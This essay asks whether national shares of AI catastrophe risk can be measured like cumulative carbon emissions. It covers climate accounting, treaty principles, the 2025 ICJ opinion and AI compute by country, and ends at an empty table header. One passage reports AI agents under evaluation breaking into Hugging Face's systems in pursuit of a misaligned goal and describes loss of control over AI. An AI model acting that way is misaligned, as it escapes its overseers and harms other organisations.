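# Can responsibility for AI catastrophe risk be assigned to countries as it is for carbon emissions?

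## The question and the argument behind it

Countries have added very unequal amounts to the carbon dioxide now in the air, and many people conclude that the biggest emitters owe the most towards dealing with climate change. Artificial intelligence poses a similar danger, because companies in two countries, the United States and China, build nearly all of the most capable models, yet a disaster involving one of those models could hurt people anywhere. Governments that want to divide the cost of preventing such a disaster may borrow the reasoning used in climate talks, but it is far from obvious that this reasoning applies to AI.

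A developer can reduce the risk of catastrophe by testing a model for longer, guarding it against theft, delaying its release or withholding it altogether. These measures burden the developer, and delaying or withholding a model also hurts the people who would have used it, many of whom live in countries that build no such models. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) lists among its main concerns that safety requirements could unduly hold back the fight against poverty. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. If a government in one of these low-use countries accepts limits on AI, it gives up gains that most of its citizens have yet to see, in order to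 reduce a danger that other countries' companies are creating. Should it matter who created the danger when governments divide the burden of preventing it?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* separates the question of who should act from the question of who should bear the cost. A neighbour with a hose should put out a fire, whoever lit it, but that answers only the first question. In the climate case, a poor country may be the right place to replace fossil fuels with clean technology while a richer country pays for it. If the same distinction is applied to AI, who created the danger matters mainly for deciding who pays. The American and Chinese governments have the most direct power over how their countries' companies train, test and guard their models, so they would have to act even if nobody blamed them for anything.

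The political philosopher David Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, gives a practical reason for settling that second question fairly. No world authority can force states to keep a climate agreement, so they are unlikely to keep it unless they think their costs are fair. They also have to persuade their own citizens that those costs are fair. This reasoning could also apply to AI, though probably less strongly, because two states have so much control over AI that they could achieve a good deal between themselves without much regard to what others think fair.

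### The danger

AI catastrophe risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a global disaster, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Misuse means that someone uses a model to do harm, for instance to make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. A catastrophe could also happen by accident, for instance through a fault in an AI system that power grids or banks depend on.

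Loss of control is the least familiar of the routes. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts under the UN General Assembly, uses the term for cases where people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts by itself. The Panel examined an incident from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents, programs that pursue a task on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. A misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it came together outside the laboratory. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, and one breach that people stopped is weak evidence about the odds of a catastrophe. It is better evidence that a failure can spread from one organisation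 to another, and the Panel warns that a local failure could also cross national borders.

For all of these routes, the concern is mainly about frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability reached so far. Few countries have the computing power to train one.

### Three senses of responsibility

A country could be "responsible" for this risk in several senses. It has causal responsibility if it helped create the risk, whether or not it is to blame. It has moral responsibility if it can be blamed because it knew or should have known about the risk and could have acted otherwise. It has remedial responsibility if it has a duty to bear the cost of preventing or repairing the harm.

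Miller gives an example in which these senses of responsibility separate. A polluter pours waste into a river with no reason to think it harmful, and the waste later turns out to have done lasting damage. The polluter caused the damage without being to blame for it, but on Miller's view must still clean the river or compensate the victims. If the polluter had read a report on the damage and kept pouring, it would also be to blame. If the polluter had gone bankrupt and vanished, the job of cleaning up might fall to the town council, even though the council neither caused the damage nor did anything wrong.

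Some people think that polluters who could not have known they were causing harm should not have to pay for it. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* describes a person who flicks a light switch that somebody has secretly rigged to set off a bomb. The person causes the explosion but is not answerable for it, because they had no way of knowing it would happen. In *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens*, the political theorist Edward Page (2011) argues similarly that states that could not reasonably have foreseen a harm seem to lack the control over their conduct that answerability requires. This dispute matters a lot for carbon because it determines how to treat countries' emissions from before the science was clear, which Miller dates to about 1985.

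Ignorance matters less as an excuse for AI. Leading scientists and industry figures have publicly ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as a legal scholar notes on Oxford Law Blogs (2025). Developers who keep building can say they doubt the danger, but they can hardly claim that nobody warned them. Miller's exceptions to the clean-up duty are likely to be a bigger problem. A polluter may escape the duty if the link between the waste and the damage is very indirect, or if the process that made the waste brought large benefits to the wider community. A country with a big AI industry could claim both exceptions.

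Expert opinion on AI does not always distinguish between the senses of responsibility. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how responsible different kinds of actor are for addressing each of a range of AI risks. Developers of general-purpose AI received the highest ratings, and governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 on most risks. But the paper defined responsibility as obligation, capability and causal influence together, so a top score for developers may mean that they create the danger, that they are best placed to reduce it, or that they ought to reduce it. Anyone deciding who should pay needs to know which of these the score reflects.

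### The argument from contribution

Climate ethicists have largely settled on three rules for dividing the cost of a shared danger, according to *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*:

- Polluter pays: those who cause a harm bear its cost.
- Beneficiary pays: those who gain from a harmful activity bear its cost.
- Ability to pay: those with the most resources bear the cost, whoever caused the harm.

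Governments argue in much the same terms. India's climate pledge rejected the idea that nations still trying to grow should feel guilty about it, and Donald Trump appealed to fairness when he took the United States out of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Miller observes that negotiators tend to pick whichever principle of justice suits them, but does not think this is mere hypocrisy, because a government that has to state a principle can no longer propose doing nothing while everyone else does something.

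Of these rules, only polluter pays makes the origin of the danger decisive. Behind it stands the argument from contribution, the reasoning that whoever contributed more to a shared danger owes more towards dealing with it. Laid out in steps, it has four premises:

1. The danger has identifiable contributors.
2. It is possible to measure each contributor's share.
3. The contributors are answerable for their shares.
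4. Those who contributed more owe more.

Carbon is the standard case. The closest published version of the argument is what Page calls the "contribution to problem principle", under which a state's burden should reflect the share of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere that it is responsible for. Page derives this principle from the more general ideas that agents are responsible for what they cause, that polluters should bear the costs they impose on others, and that states are responsible for harm originating with people and firms inside their borders. The argument depends heavily on the idea about states, which is easy to overlook in premise (3). Power stations, factories and drivers emitted most of the carbon, while governments only had authority over them. For AI, assigning responsibility to countries likewise requires holding them responsible for what a handful of companies do inside their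 borders.

Premises (1) and (2) are factual claims, and carbon emissions satisfy them unusually well. Carbon dioxide mixes evenly through the atmosphere, so a tonne has the same effect wherever it was emitted, and a country's emissions can be added up. Page points out that this mixing also makes it impossible to trace a particular flood or drought to a particular country's emissions. Premises (3) and (4) are moral claims, so better measurements could not establish them.

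Philosophers have criticised premise (4) even as it applies to carbon. Caney (2009) treats the polluter-pays principle as important but finds three limitations in it, then considers ability to pay. Page wants an account that combines wealth, past emissions and benefit. Miller is the most sceptical, arguing that the damage from emissions is not proportional to their amount. Miller estimates that long-term warming would not have exceeded 1°C if the world had stopped emitting in about 1985, and most of the harm that people now fear comes from what later emissions add to earlier ones. Miller would instead ask every country able to lift its people out of poverty to bear the same cost per head.

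Contribution therefore seems to be a sound reason for asking more of one country than another, but a poor way to determine everything a country owes. If all four premises held for AI, the United States and China would owe more than Kenya or Norway because of their contributions, and Norway might still owe more than Kenya for another reason. Each premise has to be tested separately, since any one of them could fail for AI while the others held.

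### Climate and AI side by side

Writers have compared climate change and AI far more often as global risks than as problems of responsibility. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, is typical. The essay presents them as the two civilisation-scale risks of the age, lists the institutions that exist for climate but not for AI, and calls for a scientific panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It refers to the people who took the risk and must now deal with it only as "we". Blomquist and colleagues, who also draw on climate, come closer to the question of responsibility. They insist that talk of a shared good must not excuse the leading AI developers and states, but they do not quantify anyone's share.

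Natalie Jones (2023), in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, finds the same habit across the study of global catastrophic risk. Early work concentrated on individuals and small groups who might destroy the world by mistake ("error") or on purpose ("terror"). Later work took in institutions and systems, but tended to describe climate change as the sum of everybody's small choices. Jones objects that this hides the difference between countries that emitted a great deal and countries that emitted very little and stand to suffer more. Jones also names AI among the areas where research on global justice is still needed. The objection applies readily to AI, because "error" and "terror" are close to what people now call accident and misuse, and an account of AI risk in those terms need not mention any country.

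Rich countries, above all the United States, long treated fairness as an obstacle in climate talks, and Jones thinks this led to three decades of disagreement. Jones argues that governments could avoid repeating this with newer risks by dealing with fairness at the outset. However, Jones's own account includes the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which tried to be fair by setting binding targets only for industrialised countries. It ran into difficulty as the economies and emissions of China, Brazil and others grew. A division of burdens that seems fair when countries sign it can soon look out of date, and this may happen sooner with AI because it moves faster than heavy industry did.

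People who ask who is responsible for AI risk usually name companies. Tech Policy Press' *Building an AI Superfund* bases its proposal on a Vermont law that makes large fossil-fuel companies pay for climate damage in proportion to their emissions. A scholar writing for Oxford Law Blogs proposes making frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what a single firm could pay. In November 2026 more than 1,000 people signed a statement, led by the Center for AI Safety, about the risks that Anthropic is taking. The Center's newsletter reports the statement and new lawsuits against AI companies in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

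Most writing on states' responsibility for AI risk is legal. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have a positive obligation to regulate AI even without scientific consensus about the threat. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, draws on the rules for nuclear accidents and cross-border environmental harm to find ways of compensating victims of AI. Some have also called for applying to AI the climate-treaty principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all states share a duty but some must do more than others. But a duty to regulate does not establish how one state's share of responsibility compares with another's. To compare shares, an argument about AI has to borrow from the long effort to work out how much carbon each country has emitted.

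## How carbon emissions are traced to countries

Researchers trace carbon dioxide to countries mostly through historical records. Nobody measured emissions in 1880, but mines and merchants recorded how much coal they produced and sold, and a tonne of coal gives off a predictable amount of carbon dioxide when it burns. Researchers use these figures to calculate emissions from coal, add emissions from cement production, and use records of farmland and forest to estimate how much carbon countries released by clearing land. Carbon Brief's *Revealed* (2023), an analysis by a climate news site, follows this method and starts in 1850, as most such work does. Earlier records are patchy, but this hardly matters for fossil fuels, which produced less than 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in the whole century before 1850, roughly what the world now emits in five weeks. Land clearing in that century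 released far more, about 93 billion tonnes.

### Why old and new tonnes count alike

Adding up a century and a half of carbon dioxide emissions makes sense because the old ones still matter. A tonne emitted in 1900 warms the planet today about as much as a tonne emitted in 2000, whichever country it came from. Individual molecules of carbon dioxide circulate between the air, plants and oceans, but once emissions have raised the level of the gas in the air, the rise is permanent for practical purposes. Methane, by contrast, lasts only about a decade in the air, so methane from 1900 has almost no effect on today's temperature.

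Warming also rises almost in proportion to total emissions. The IPCC (Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change) estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide raises the global surface temperature by 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. A country's share of the emissions is therefore also its share of the warming they cause. If each new tonne caused more warming than the one before, somebody would have to decide whether countries that started emitting later should pay a higher rate than those that started early.

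However, this linear relationship holds only between emissions and temperature. Two degrees of warming may well do more than twice the damage of one, so Miller's objection that damage is out of proportion to emissions still stands.

### Working out a country's share

A country's cumulative emissions are all the greenhouse gas it has emitted since a chosen starting year. Its share is a simple fraction:

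country's share = country's cumulative emissions ÷ world's cumulative emissions

*World's biggest historic polluter* (Evans, 2026) puts American emissions of carbon dioxide between 1850 and 2025 at 542 billion tonnes, which makes the United States responsible for about a fifth of the world total of 2,651 billion. China comes next with 336 billion tonnes, or 13%, and the 27 countries of the European Union together account for 12%.

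Multiplying the American total by the IPCC's figure gives about 0.24°C of warming (542 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45). Across that figure's likely range, the warming caused by American carbon dioxide runs from 0.15°C to 0.34°C. The American share of the world's warming from carbon dioxide stays at 20.4%, because the same figure multiplies both the American total and the world total. Scientists can therefore know the American share even if they are quite unsure how much warming the world's carbon dioxide has caused.

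### Choices that change the answer

That calculation counted only carbon dioxide, included land clearing, began in 1850, used today's borders and assigned each tonne to the country where it was emitted. People dispute all of these choices. Beynon, Wickstead and Veale (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries*, tested how much these choices matter by applying many combinations of them to the main datasets. Their working paper for the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, concentrates on two lists of countries from the UN climate convention. Annex I contains 42 developed countries, including Russia and Turkey. Annex II contains the 23 Annex I countries with a formal duty to help pay for climate action in poorer countries.

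| What counts | Annex I, since 1850 | Annex I, since 1990 | Annex II, since 1850 | Annex II, since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All greenhouse gases, with land use | 49–51% | 36–39% | 36–39% | 29–32% |
| Contribution to the rise in temperature | 46% | 33% | 34% | 25% |
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry only | 62% | 46–48% | 49% | 35–37% |

Developed countries, on the broad definition, have therefore produced about half of all greenhouse gas emissions since 1850. When Beynon polled dozens of colleagues and contacts, some of them climate negotiators, virtually all guessed that the 23 Annex II countries alone had produced at least 60%. Estimates of total world emissions differ by up to 30% between datasets, but estimates of the developed countries' share differ little.

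Moving the starting year from 1850 to any year before about 1950 barely changes countries' shares of emissions. From the 1970s on, each later starting year noticeably lowers the developed countries' share, because emissions grew so fast in China and other developing countries. The world has produced 40–45% of all its greenhouse gas emissions since 1990.

Counting methane and nitrous oxide as well as carbon dioxide raises the share of countries with a lot of farming, because cattle, rice paddies and fertiliser give off these gases. It more than doubles India's contribution to warming and raises China's and Brazil's by about 55%, but raises Germany's, Britain's and Japan's by less than 15%. Counting land use also raises some countries' shares. Clearing land accounts for around 85% of the warming from Brazil's carbon dioxide, so Brazil is among the largest historical contributors when land use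 is included but a fairly minor one otherwise. Some analysts leave land use out because the estimates are so poor. Beynon and colleagues cite an uncertainty of 70% either way, compared with 8% for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry. But leaving it out favours countries that cleared forests over countries that burned coal.

When a factory in China makes a washing machine for a family in France, the emissions can be counted as Chinese or French. Counting emissions from traded goods toward the buyer's country lowers China's share of historical emissions from 12.1% to 11.1%, according to Carbon Brief, and raises Britain's by a fraction of a percentage point. The data go back only to 1990. Earlier data might not change these shares much, since Britain, Germany and the United States were once the main exporters of carbon-heavy goods.

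Counting colonial emissions differently makes a bigger difference, at least to a few countries. Carbon Brief reassigned emissions from colonies to whichever country ruled them at the time, on the grounds that the rulers had the final say. Britain's share of carbon dioxide emissions since 1850 rises from 3.0% to 5.1%, and the Dutch share nearly triples to 1.4%, mainly because of forests cleared in Indonesia. India's total falls by 15%. Carbon Brief thinks the rulers were responsible for some of their colonies' emissions, but not all. For developed countries as a group, the change adds only about five percentage points to their share of all greenhouse gas emissions.

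Population alters the ranking more than anything else. Carbon Brief divided each country's total, colonies included, by its population in 2023. The Netherlands came first with 2,014 tonnes per person and Britain second with 1,922, while the United States had 1,560, China 217 and India 52. Beynon and colleagues think such figures are a bad guide to who owes what. Suppose one country has a million people, another a billion, and both have emitted the same amount per person. If that made them equally responsible and they paid equal sums, each person in the small country would pay a thousand times as much. Hannah Ritchie, in *Who has contributed most to global warming?*, also prefers unadjusted totals. Ritchie argues that readers know a populous country will have a big total, but they take a per-person figure as a judgment of the people living there now.

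Those are good reasons not to use emissions per head to set each country's share of the costs. They do not refute the idea behind the figures, that every person has an equal claim on the atmosphere, but applying that idea requires a different calculation.

### Equal shares of a carbon budget

A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit while keeping warming below a chosen limit. *Wealthy Countries Have Blown Through Their Carbon Budgets*, published in Scientific American in 2023, added everything emitted so far to the amount that could still be emitted with an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. It divided the sum by the world's population to get a budget per person, then multiplied that by each country's population to get a national budget. The United States, Russia and the European Union had already exceeded their budgets, while China was approaching its limit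 and India was far below its own.

By the end of 2023, according to Carbon Brief, the world had emitted 2,558 billion tonnes and had 208 billion left to emit. Together, these amounts come to about 344 tonnes for each person alive. Americans had emitted around four and a half times that amount per person, and Indians less than a sixth of it.

If India used the rest of its budget, however, the world would go far past 1.5°C. "You're sort of entitled to it, but you can't burn it," the climate scientist Piers Forster told the magazine. The budgets make more sense as a record of debts, in which countries that exceeded their budgets owe something to countries that have to stop emitting before they have used theirs up.

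In 2020, the economic anthropologist Jason Hickel used a similar method with a stricter limit. He counted mainly fossil-fuel emissions, and only those above each country's equal share. Beynon and colleagues report that he found Annex I countries responsible for 90% of the excess. The same countries produced about half of all emissions. Both figures can be right because the 90% covers only the excess. Using it to assign responsibility assumes that the atmosphere belongs equally to everyone and that a country does no wrong until it exceeds its share. These are moral premises, so better data would not settle whether to accept them.

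### How contribution entered the climate treaties

The UN climate convention of 1992 says that countries should protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" (usually shortened to CBDR), and that developed countries should take the lead. The principle gives two reasons for asking more of a country, that it did more to cause the problem and that it is more able to address it, but governments have never agreed how much weight to give each. At the Rio summit, where countries signed the convention, the United States stated for the record that it accepted a special leadership role for developed countries because of their wealth and expertise, but did not accept any liability.

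In 1997, during the talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol, Brazil proposed a formula for measuring historical responsibility. Industrialised countries would cut their combined emissions by 30% and divide the cut according to how much each had contributed to the rise in global temperature. Early industrialisers such as Britain would have faced the steepest cuts, because their old emissions were still warming the planet. Countries that missed their targets would have paid into a fund for clean development in poorer countries. Developing countries had no targets under the plan, so the formula divided responsibility only among industrialised countries.

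Negotiators referred the formula to the convention's scientific advisers instead of adopting it, and researchers studied it for much of the following decade. Negotiators set the Kyoto targets by bargaining. The proposed fund became, in altered form, Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, which let rich countries earn credits by paying for emission cuts in poor ones. Brazil's proposal is the closest governments have come to making the argument from contribution a treaty rule, and they rejected it even though the science behind it was largely sound.

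In 2012 Todd Stern, then the American climate envoy, argued that the world could no longer have two distinct categories of country with different responsibilities. Some developing countries replied that their own emissions were necessary for survival while those of rich countries were luxuries. Their argument implies that emissions can differ morally even if every tonne has the same effect on the climate. The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) but added that countries should apply it in the light of their national circumstances. Each government now sets its own target. Applying CBDR to AI would mean using a principle that has never specified the size of any country's obligation.

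The Paris Agreement has an article on "loss and damage", meaning harm that countries can no longer avoid, but the decision adopting the agreement states that the article provides no basis for liability or compensation.

### The court opinion of 2025

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on states' legal obligations on climate change. It rejected the argument that the climate treaties had replaced the ordinary rules on when a state is responsible for wrongdoing. The Court also found that the passage denying liability under the Paris Agreement left those rules in force, so it did not help the big emitters.

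The Court pointed out that lawyers and scientists mean different things by "attribution". Climate scientists use it to mean estimating how much each of several causes contributed to a change, while international lawyers use it to mean establishing that an act or a failure to act was a state's own. Attributing a fifth of carbon dioxide emissions to the United States is attribution only in the scientific sense. It does not establish whether emissions from a Texan refinery count as conduct of the United States.

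Under the duty to prevent serious environmental harm, a state is legally responsible if it fails to take the measures within its power, not merely because it emits. Lawyers call this standard due diligence. Two countries with identical emissions could therefore be in different legal positions if one had regulated its industry carefully and the other had not. The argument from contribution does not account for this difference.

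*Apportioning Historical Responsibility After the ICJ's Climate Advisory Opinion* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports that the International Court of Justice held that scientists can determine each state's total contribution to global emissions, past and present. The Court also held that a state can legally be held responsible even when many others are involved, and accepted that where several actors combine to cause an injury, each may be responsible for part of it. But it gave no method for calculating each share. The post cites the lawyers Federica Paddeu and Miles Jackson, who say there is still little practice in international law of allocating responsibility among many actors. A state seeking compensation would also have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the wrongful conduct and its own loss.

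Shares of cumulative emissions, though the obvious measure, fit the Court's reasoning badly because they include tonnes that a state emitted lawfully. A court would have to separate those from the tonnes that the state should have prevented. That would mean estimating what the state would have emitted if it had taken proper care, and no dataset contains that number.

Many countries support the opinion, but some important emitters do not. On 20 May 2026 the UN General Assembly endorsed it by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions (allAfrica, 2026). The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia voted against. Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) describes an American campaign to make Vanuatu, the Pacific island state behind the resolution, withdraw it. In January the United States had announced that it would leave the 1992 convention. The opinion is not binding, but national courts have begun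 to use it, including one that found the Dutch government was doing too little to protect people on the Caribbean island of Bonaire.

### From emissions to damage, one company at a time

The causal link that the Court requires has to run from one party's emissions to another's loss. Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, tried to trace this whole link for individual fossil fuel companies. They started with each company's emissions, including those from customers burning its products. Then they ran a simple climate model twice, once with all the world's emissions and once without that company's, and attributed the difference in global temperature to the company. They used that difference to estimate how much hotter the five hottest days of the year had become in each region, and then estimated how much economic growth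 was lost to the extra heat.

"Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability" estimates that extreme heat caused by emissions from 111 companies cost the world economy about 28 trillion dollars between 1991 and 2020. Chevron's part was between 791 billion and 3.6 trillion dollars, and tropical countries that had emitted little bore a disproportionate share of the loss.

This partly answers Page's point about particular floods and droughts. Callahan and Mankin compare how bad the heat would have been with and without the company's emissions, so they do not need to follow any molecule from a refinery to a heatwave. But the width of the Chevron estimate shows how much uncertainty is added between emissions and economic losses. The early steps rest on well-tested physics, while the last relies on a statistical relationship between heat and economic growth that economists still argue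 about.

Company accounts cover some of the same emissions as national accounts. When a driver in Germany burns Chevron's petrol, the emissions are counted under Germany in national accounts and under Chevron in company accounts. Billing both in full would charge for the same emissions twice.

### Ignorance, death and inheritance

The excuse of ignorance fits early emitters well, since a Lancashire mill owner in 1860 had no reason to think coal smoke would warm the planet. One reply is to count emissions only from a later date. Miller's date is about 1985, and Beynon and colleagues mention two others: 1979, when discussions at the UN General Assembly showed a marked rise in awareness of climate change, and 1990, when the first IPCC report appeared.

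Counting emissions from a later date reduces the developed countries' share of responsibility by less than one might expect. Annex I's share of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry drops from 62% to about 47% if the count starts in 1990 instead of 1850. In an earlier model by Beynon of who should pay for climate finance, the 23 Annex II countries owed 83% of the money if the count started in 1900, 77% if it started in 1979 and 76% if it started in 1990. That model also took account of income, which partly explains why the result changed so little.

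Another reply is that a country, like Miller's river polluter, might owe something even for emissions it didn't know were harmful. Those who think the person with the rigged light switch owes nothing will disagree. But although ignorance is a good defence against blame, it is a weaker reason for leaving victims to bear the cost of the damage. Somebody has to bear it, and if the emitter's ignorance excuses it from paying, the cost falls on people in places like Vanuatu, who were just as ignorant and got none of the coal-fired growth.

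Nearly everyone who emitted carbon before the Second World War is dead. This would be a serious difficulty if responsibility belonged to individuals, but defenders of historical responsibility assign it to states, which outlive their citizens and routinely honour treaties and repay bonds from before most of those citizens were born. This argument works well for the United States, which has been the same state throughout, but less well for the Soviet Union or Austria-Hungary, which no longer exist. Carbon Brief assigns the emissions of all the Soviet republics to Russia because Moscow made the decisions. This raises Russia's total by two-fifths, though the emissions could reasonably have been divided differently. In any case, the objection does not apply to a large part of the problem, because anyone aged 36 or over was alive for all of the emissions since 1990.

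Younger people can still object that they never chose these emissions, since a German born in 2000 had no say over the power stations of 1960. The usual answer is that they benefit from past emissions, which went into buildings and infrastructure that people still use. This seems right, but it relies on a different principle, that the beneficiary pays. Under that principle, what young Germans owe should depend on how much they gained rather than on how much Germany emitted. A country's gains may not match its emissions. Ukraine burned a great deal of coal under Soviet rule and is not rich today, while some of the gains from early industry, such as medicines and machinery, spread to countries that had emitted very little.

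The case for charging states in proportion to their emissions is therefore fairly strong for emissions since the 1980s, because governments knew by then that emissions were harmful and many of the people responsible are still alive. For older emissions, the case must also rely on how much states benefited from them or how wealthy states are now.

### What makes carbon traceable

Several features of carbon emissions make the tracing possible, and they can serve as a yardstick for AI:

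- Every country emits the same substance, so a single unit, the tonne, measures what each of them has done.
- Tonnes add up. A country's emissions have about the same effect whatever other countries emit and whoever emitted first, so the shares come to 100% and nobody has to divide a joint effect.
- Every tonne pushes in the same direction. No government can say that its carbon dioxide cools the planet.
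- The effect lasts, which is why a total since 1850 means something.
- Ordinary commercial records of fuel show roughly how much each country emitted, even for years when nobody was trying to measure it.
- Emissions have an address. A chimney stands in one country, under one government's authority, and nobody can copy a tonne of carbon dioxide or steal it and emit it again somewhere else.
- The warming has already begun and thermometers record it. Researchers are dividing up something that has happened, and they can work out the shares without knowing exactly how much harm it will do.
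- There is a period, roughly 1979 to 1990, after which governments could no longer plead ignorance.

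## Measuring a country's part in AI risk

The second premise of the argument from contribution is that researchers can measure each contributor's share of the danger. For carbon, they count tonnes. AI has no equivalent unit, and the nearest thing is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Frontier models need enormous amounts of it, and it comes from chips, which people can count. But a country's compute could mean the chips on its soil, those its companies own or those its developers use, and researchers could instead count models, chip factories or users. These choices change a country's measured share far more than the equivalent choices do for carbon.

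### Where the compute is and who owns it

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of linked AI chips) in May 2025, and China had 15%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70%, and Google alone had about a quarter.

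China's share did fall, but it is very unlikely to have dropped by two-thirds in seven months, so most of the gap between 15% and 5% probably comes from how Epoch counted. The 15% figure comes from a list of clusters Epoch could identify. According to *US vs China*, an anonymous website that uses the data, the list covers only about 10–20% of the world's cluster performance. A share based on so small a sample could easily be wrong by several percentage points. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. But the list misses American clusters too, so China's true share could be higher or lower than 15%.

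The second figure is based on chip sales, so its coverage is much better, but it assigns chips to their known buyers and so leaves out those smuggled into China despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, with a median estimate of 660,000. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard measure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold worldwide by then at roughly 20 million H100 equivalents. Including smuggled chips would therefore raise China's share from just over 5% to between 7% and 13%, and to 8% or 9% on the median estimate.

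Estimates of smuggling rely on indirect evidence, such as indictments and gaps in trade records. For example, China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of server exports to China, as Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out these rentals, and so do its smuggling estimates, which cover only chips that physically entered China. Rented chips are also hard to assign to one country. If a Chinese company trains a model on American-owned chips in Malaysia, the compute is Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use.

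Epoch's newest figures, published in October 2026 and updated in November, use customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step in which a factory assembles a finished chip, so trade records show where most of them went next. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news story on the data. China's share was 18% by number of chips, but many of its chips are less powerful.

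The customs figure for China is close to the ownership figure with smuggled chips added. Both methods therefore suggest that China has about 10% of the world's AI compute and the United States a little over 70%.

The choice of starting year, which caused much argument over carbon, hardly matters for AI compute. The world's stock tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old when the year ended. But the same growth means that countries' shares can go out of date quickly. Epoch's 2025 list of planned clusters included a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and a 3-gigawatt site in South Korea, while all the data centres OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 had a combined capacity of 1.9 gigawatts.

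### From chip factories to users

Carbon can be counted where companies extract the fuel, where somebody burns it, or where people buy the goods made with it. In AI, making chips is roughly like extracting the fuel, training a model is roughly like burning it, and using the model is roughly like buying those goods.

Training seems the best stage to measure, because the developer decides how capable the model will be and how carefully to test and guard it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and Britain. The count includes models that Epoch's staff chose for technical advances, historical significance or frequent citation, and a minor Chinese model counts for as much as the most powerful American one. Adding up training compute avoids this equal weighting.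 Poleg does this in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, using Epoch's data up to August 2026, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute.

The data are worst for the models that matter most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as the size of their largest models or how long they trained them. Researchers can estimate training compute from hardware and other clues, but Poleg has to leave out any model without an estimate. Coal merchants left usable sales records, but AI companies have commercial reasons to keep the equivalent figures secret.

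Counting at the point of extraction, which for AI means where chips and their inputs are made, gives a very different ranking. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Its most advanced machines come from ASML in the Netherlands, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory the chips need. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks the critical parts: advanced wafers, the packaging that joins chips to their memory, and the memory itself. TSMC supplies the first two.

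Measured by trade, more countries have a part in AI. Exports of AI-related goods reached 3.8 trillion dollars in 2025, with China accounting for 18%, Taiwan 12% and Hong Kong 11%, according to an Allianz Trade study covered in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. But that category makes up 15% of world trade, so it must include a lot of equipment unrelated to frontier models.

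Even within the supply chain, a country's measured part depends on whether one counts its companies or what happens on its territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centres, and records which countries take part in each. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland supply nine elements, but Switzerland itself hosts only one of the 137. Vietnam's companies supply one element, while its territory hosts four. The same question arises for carbon emissions when a Swiss firm owns a coal mine in Colombia.

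Consumption accounting would spread responsibility most widely. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). Users help pay for the next generation of models. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from 9 to 30 billion dollars in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch thinks such growth lets the company obtain a larger share of the world's compute. But someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter knows nothing about the developer's safeguards and can't change them. Buyers of washing machines are in a similar position with manufacturing emissions, which is one reason to be wary of consumption accounting in general.

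| Measure | Date | United States | China | Elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
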